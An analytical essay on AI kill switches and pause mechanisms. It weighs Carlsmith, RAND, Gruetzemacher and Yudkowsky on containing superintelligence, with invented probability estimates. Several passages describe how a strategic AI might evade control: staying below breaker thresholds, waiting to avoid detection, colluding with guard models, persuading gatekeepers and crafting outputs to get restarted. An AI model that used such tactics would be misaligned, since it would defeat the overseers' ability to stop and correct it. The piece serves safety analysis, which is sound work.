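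Yudkowsky tried a version of this idea more than a decade ago in his AI box experiment. He played a confined superintelligence and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. He often won, though not always, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The players kept their conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. Each gatekeeper also decided alone, whereas an operator can require several people to agree.

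More capable systems may also give fewer warnings. According to Carlsmith, a system turns against its operators when it judges its best way of doing so to be better than its best way of cooperating. A weak system may misjudge its chances, try something and get caught, while a stronger one judges better and waits. So if a more capable model makes fewer recorded attempts than the one it replaced, it isn't necessarily better behaved.

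A breaker's record is hard to interpret because the breaker stops mostly careless systems and leaves the careful ones running. Suppose 90 of 100 dangerous systems are careless and 10 are careful, and the breaker catches 90% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. It stops 81 careless systems and, on average, half a careful one. Careful systems made up a tenth of the dangerous systems at the start, but they make up about half of those still running. The log records dozens of successful halts and almost nothing about the systems that remain. Stopping 81 dangerous systems is still a considerable benefit, unless the careful ones are the only ones that could do irreparable harm.

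### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Carlsmith thinks people would need some kind of superhuman help to confine a superintelligence reliably. He finds the stronger claim, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent, worryingly plausible but not obviously true.

If the claim is true, the defence creates a new danger, because guards powerful enough to stop the system might be able to take over if they joined forces with it. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests such cooperation is possible, since hundreds of agents organised themselves even though their operator intended each to work alone.

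Carlsmith's alternative is to assemble the superhuman help from weaker parts. Many copies of a slightly less capable system, a specialised program that only looks for security flaws, and human reviewers might together notice things that none would notice alone. They would also have the advantage that recognising a harmful plan in progress is usually easier than thinking of every possible plan beforehand.

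This works only if the operators can trust the helpers guarding the system. Humans and AI systems too weak to scheme count as trusted, but another copy of the guarded system does not. Operators can test untrusted guards by planting fake harmful outputs and checking that the guards report them, and can limit communication between the guards and the system. But a superintelligence might collude with its guards in ways that only a superhuman reviewer could detect, so Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted guards "an extremely dicey game".

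His view of full superintelligence is fairly close to the pessimists'. He recommends strong scepticism towards any safety plan that requires people to robustly restrict a superintelligence's options, and he thinks people will probably also need a mature science of shaping its motivations. But he thinks imperfect restrictions can still be useful. They are most promising for earlier, weaker systems, which could then help people prepare for stronger ones.

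### Limits on any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025) summarises their report for RAND, an American research organisation. The report looks for safeguards based on limits in computation, information theory and physics that would constrain even a superintelligence. Some calculations would need more computing power than any system could obtain. A system cannot extract information that a message does not contain, and it cannot move objects without machines or people.

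Their main example is a thought experiment in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan becomes more capable, eventually able to invent new physics, Alice and Bob add protections. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a secret random key as long as the message and used only once.

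A one-digit message shows how the pad works. Alice wants to send Bob 1 for yes or 0 for no. Beforehand, they privately toss a coin. If it lands heads, she will send the opposite digit, and if tails, the true one. AIvan intercepts a 1, which means yes if the coin landed tails and no if it landed heads. The coin was equally likely to land either way, so AIvan learns nothing about her answer from the digit alone, and more intelligence would not change that.

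AIvan could still try to persuade Bob to reveal how the coin landed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion never works for certain, and that controls can require several people to cooperate. If AIvan needs five people to agree and has an independent 50% chance of persuading each, it has about a 3% chance of persuading them all. If it has a 90% chance with each, that rises to 59%. Requiring five people therefore works well against a fairly persuasive system but poorly against an extremely persuasive one, although even then there is a 41% chance that someone refuses and might raise the alarm.

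*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that humans have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND recommends. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian nuclear equipment after crossing an air gap, a complete separation from outside networks. Encryption fails if an attacker talks someone into giving up the key. A superintelligence should be able to do at least as well.

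This is a strong objection to any promise of perfect security, but not to the claim that safeguards cause delay. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say only that safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" an attack, and they present this as a hypothesis to test. An attacker who has to find and deceive a person inside the building has more to do than one who can connect from anywhere.

The commentary's objection about scale is harder to answer. A one-time pad protects a message, but a hostile system could target weapons, power stations, food supplies or millions of connected machines. Protecting them all would take years, and a rapidly improving system might not leave that much time.

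*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* reports a literature search that found no published proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling highly capable machines is solvable. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they try to solve it. However, the missing proof does not show that control is impossible, and a mechanism that gains three days does not need to solve the whole problem.

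The limits are most useful before a system spreads. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt society and probably would not fully work, because the network has so many alternative routes.

### Deterrence and exposure

A pause mechanism might also change what a system attempts. Gruetzemacher argues that well-protected infrastructure and credible containment plans would deter a hostile system, because the system would be less certain that a takeover could succeed.

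Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It will attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. A breaker that cuts the chance from 60% to 30% therefore prevents the attempt, even though three in ten attempts would still succeed. But a superintelligence would still attempt a takeover if the breaker only cut its chance from 99% to 90%.

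Operators can also make cooperation more attractive. Carlsmith suggests offering AI systems things that are useful for many different goals, such as limited control over some computing power. If such an offer raised the value of cooperating from 40 to 95, the superintelligence with a 90% chance of success would also hold back. But a system that could probably take everything would need a very large offer, so he is more optimistic about making such offers to weaker systems. He is wary of punishing failed attempts, for moral and practical reasons.

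Deterrence fails if the system has little to lose. Gruetzemacher notes that a system may take significant risks if it knows its developers will soon replace it. In the example, if the prospect of replacement lowers the value of cooperating to 5, a 10% chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

Nine such attempts in ten would fail, and many of the failures would reveal the system's intentions. A breaker can therefore help even if it doesn't deter the system, because it leaves the system only risky ways to cause harm. Gruetzemacher credits Vermeer and Heitzenrater with the similar idea that good security would force a superintelligence to rely on methods people might detect, such as persuading employees. A breaker helps in this way only if people survive both the failed attempts and the one in ten that succeeds.

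### The alignment dilemma

One argument against pause mechanisms is that they work only on systems aligned enough not to need them. A misaligned system will prevent people from stopping it, and although an aligned system will stop when asked, people have no need to stop it.

The dilemma holds in general only if every aligned system is harmless and every misaligned system is unstoppable. There are several kinds of exception.

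Even an aligned system may need to be stopped after an accident. Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a hospital and shares the hospital's goals completely. Someone enters a dose in the wrong units, and the agent starts ordering a thousand times too much. It needs to be stopped, and it will stop when asked. Several aligned agents can also cause unintended harm together, as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, quoted in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* (2026), thinks the debate about kill switches feeds the misleading idea that the greatest risk is an AI with a will of its own.

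Alignment also comes in degrees, and willingness to be stopped is only one part of it. A system may misunderstand what its users want, and so need to be paused, but still leave its off-switch alone, as a robot uncertain about human preferences does in the off-switch game.

Conitzer uses this gap when he recommends adding the goal of shutdown as a failsafe on top of other alignment techniques. The shutdown goal might still hold if those techniques failed to make the system's useful work safe. But the same training would probably produce both the shutdown goal and the safe behavior, so a flaw in that training could easily damage both.

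A misaligned system may also lack the ability to continue, even if its goals favor continuing. In July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents by revoking their access, without having to change their goals first.

The dilemma applies more strongly to mechanisms that depend on the system's cooperation. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) distinguishes internal kill switches, which modify the AI agent and require special access to it, from external ones. The external switches it studies must get the agent to accept correction from outside. A system that firmly refuses correction defeats these switches, but refusal alone does not prevent a power cut.

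The dilemma also largely holds for a superintelligent system that is badly misaligned, knows about the pause mechanism, and can act where the mechanism can't stop it. Such a system would probably avoid the trigger, and if the trigger fired anyway, it might have prepared for the halt. If Thorstad is right to doubt catastrophic resistance, such systems may be less likely than the pessimists think, but the mechanism would still do little against any that did appear.

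Operators must also decide whether to install a breaker before they know which kind of system they will have. A developer that believes its next model is aligned could be wrong, and its tests may not reveal the mistake. A breaker that works on all but the most dangerous systems is still useful to that developer.

### An estimate for a 72-hour pause

The steps in judging a pause mechanism can be combined in a simple estimate. Suppose that a breaker is meant to stop a system for 72 hours. On average, the halt buys:

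chance that the trigger fires before serious harm × chance that the halt then holds × 72 hours

The numbers in the table are invented and only show how the steps combine. Nobody knows the true values, least of all for a superintelligent system.

| Kind of system | Chance the trigger fires | Chance the halt holds | Average time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-strategic | 0.9 | 0.95 | about 62 hours |
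| Strategic but limited | 0.5 | 0.6 | about 22 hours |
| Superintelligent and misaligned | 0.05 | 0.1 | about 20 minutes |

The last average is misleading, because nobody would actually get a 20-minute pause. On these assumptions, the mechanism buys the full 72 hours in one case out of 200 and nothing in the other 199. (A halt that held for part of the time would fall in between.)

Since the chances multiply, improving one step achieves little while the other remains weak. Suppose safeguards based on physical limits raised the chance of holding a superintelligence from 0.1 to 0.9. The average would rise only to about three hours, because the trigger's chance of firing would still be 0.05. If better monitoring also raised that chance to 0.5, the average would be about 32 hours.

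The two chances are also connected. A superintelligent system that trips the breaker by mistake may be unprepared, and the halt is more likely to hold, whereas one that trips it deliberately probably expects to defeat the halt or benefit from it.

The formula leaves out the delay a mechanism causes without firing, when a system slows down to stay below the threshold. In the earlier threshold example, a system that needed 10,000 harmful units took 250 hours instead of one, a delay of 249 hours. Non-strategic automation does not slow down to avoid a trigger, so it has no such delay. Suppose the strategic but limited system stays below the threshold in the half of cases where the trigger does not fire. The average delay is then about 125 hours (0.5 × 249), nearly six times the delay from the halt.

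A superintelligent system might need far fewer units. The next table assumes the system stays below the threshold in the 95% of cases where the trigger does not fire.

| What the superintelligent system needs | Average delay from staying below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10,000 counted units | about 237 hours |
| 1,000 counted units | about 24 hours |
| 100 counted units | about 2.4 hours |
| Only actions the breaker does not count | none |

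Even with 100 units, the delay is nearly seven times as long as the 20 minutes from the halt. But the system has a reason to stay below the threshold only if it wants to avoid the halt. If it expects to defeat nine halts in ten, it may decide not to go slowly. Many copies with separate triggers would also shorten the delay.

Both sides could accept the estimate for non-strategic automation. For a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that both chances are close to zero and that the system would find actions the breaker does not count. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument is mainly about whether a halt or another barrier would hold, and whether trying to get past it would expose the system. Gruetzemacher's case for deterrence is about whether the system would attempt the harm, which the formula does not include.

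The two sides also weigh each kind of system differently. Suppose that 60 of the next 100 emergencies come from non-strategic automation, 39 from strategic but limited systems, and one from a superintelligent system. The halt gains about 45 hours on average across all 100. That average matters little to someone who thinks the superintelligent system would kill everyone, since the mechanism would almost certainly fail in the emergency that matters most. Someone who expects to face the weaker systems first, and to learn from them, has good reason to want the mechanism.

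Officials might use the 72 hours to identify an attacker. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants planned the US government's response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. But 72 hours might be too short, since OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own agents.

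People may also use the pause to study what the system produced. Conitzer gives the example of a system that works in complete isolation and whose developers read its answers only after shutting it down. The system could have written those answers to trick them into restarting it outside the sandbox. Reading the system's work could therefore be one of the riskier things people do during a 72-hour pause.

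### False confidence

A breaker that works some of the time could make people less safe if they trusted it too much. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* notes that policymakers increasingly call for ways to halt running systems, as in the commitments from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, although experiments have not confirmed that kill switches work. This suggests that policy has moved ahead of testing, but it does not show that anyone has taken more risks because of a kill switch.

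We can use the invented estimate to work out how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. Suppose, generously, that a halt prevents the disaster whenever the trigger fires and the halt holds. For strategic but limited systems, this happens 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), so 70% of disasters still occur. If a company ran 50% more of these systems because it felt protected, it would have 5% more disasters than before (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

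| Kind of system | Disasters prevented | Increase in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-strategic | 85.5% | about 590% |
| Strategic but limited | 30% | about 43% |
| Superintelligent and misaligned | 0.5% | about 0.5% |

False confidence is therefore a weak objection to breakers on ordinary automation, because people would have to use nearly seven times as much automation to lose the benefit. But it is a very strong objection to treating a breaker as a reason to build a superintelligent system. With these numbers, even a tiny increase in willingness to build one would outweigh the breaker's protection.

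Something similar could happen in politics. Gruetzemacher recommends better protection partly because governments can start on it without slowing AI development or solving alignment. That makes his proposals easier to adopt, but could also give governments an excuse to avoid harder measures. Yudkowsky and Soares would see that as a serious loss, since they think no one should build the system at all.

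Operators can reduce false confidence by trying to defeat their own mechanisms. Carlsmith calls this stress-testing and says the attackers need abilities similar to those of the system people are worried about. Operators can test some dangerous plans safely by splitting them into parts. If an escape would take five steps, for example, the team can attempt each step separately, so that no single success results in an escape.

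If a team tries to defeat a halt mechanism 30 times and fails every time, its true success rate is probably below 10%. At exactly 10%, there would be only about a 4% chance of 30 failures in a row. This estimate applies only to that team and the kinds of attack it tried. As Carlsmith points out, an equally capable system might think of something the team missed.

Testing a pause mechanism meant for a superintelligence would require attackers with superhuman abilities. If those attackers were AI systems that people could not trust, they might deliberately leave a weakness unreported. Operators can measure how often a pause mechanism stops ordinary automation and roughly estimate how often it would stop limited strategic systems, but they have no comparable way to measure its chances of stopping a superintelligent one.
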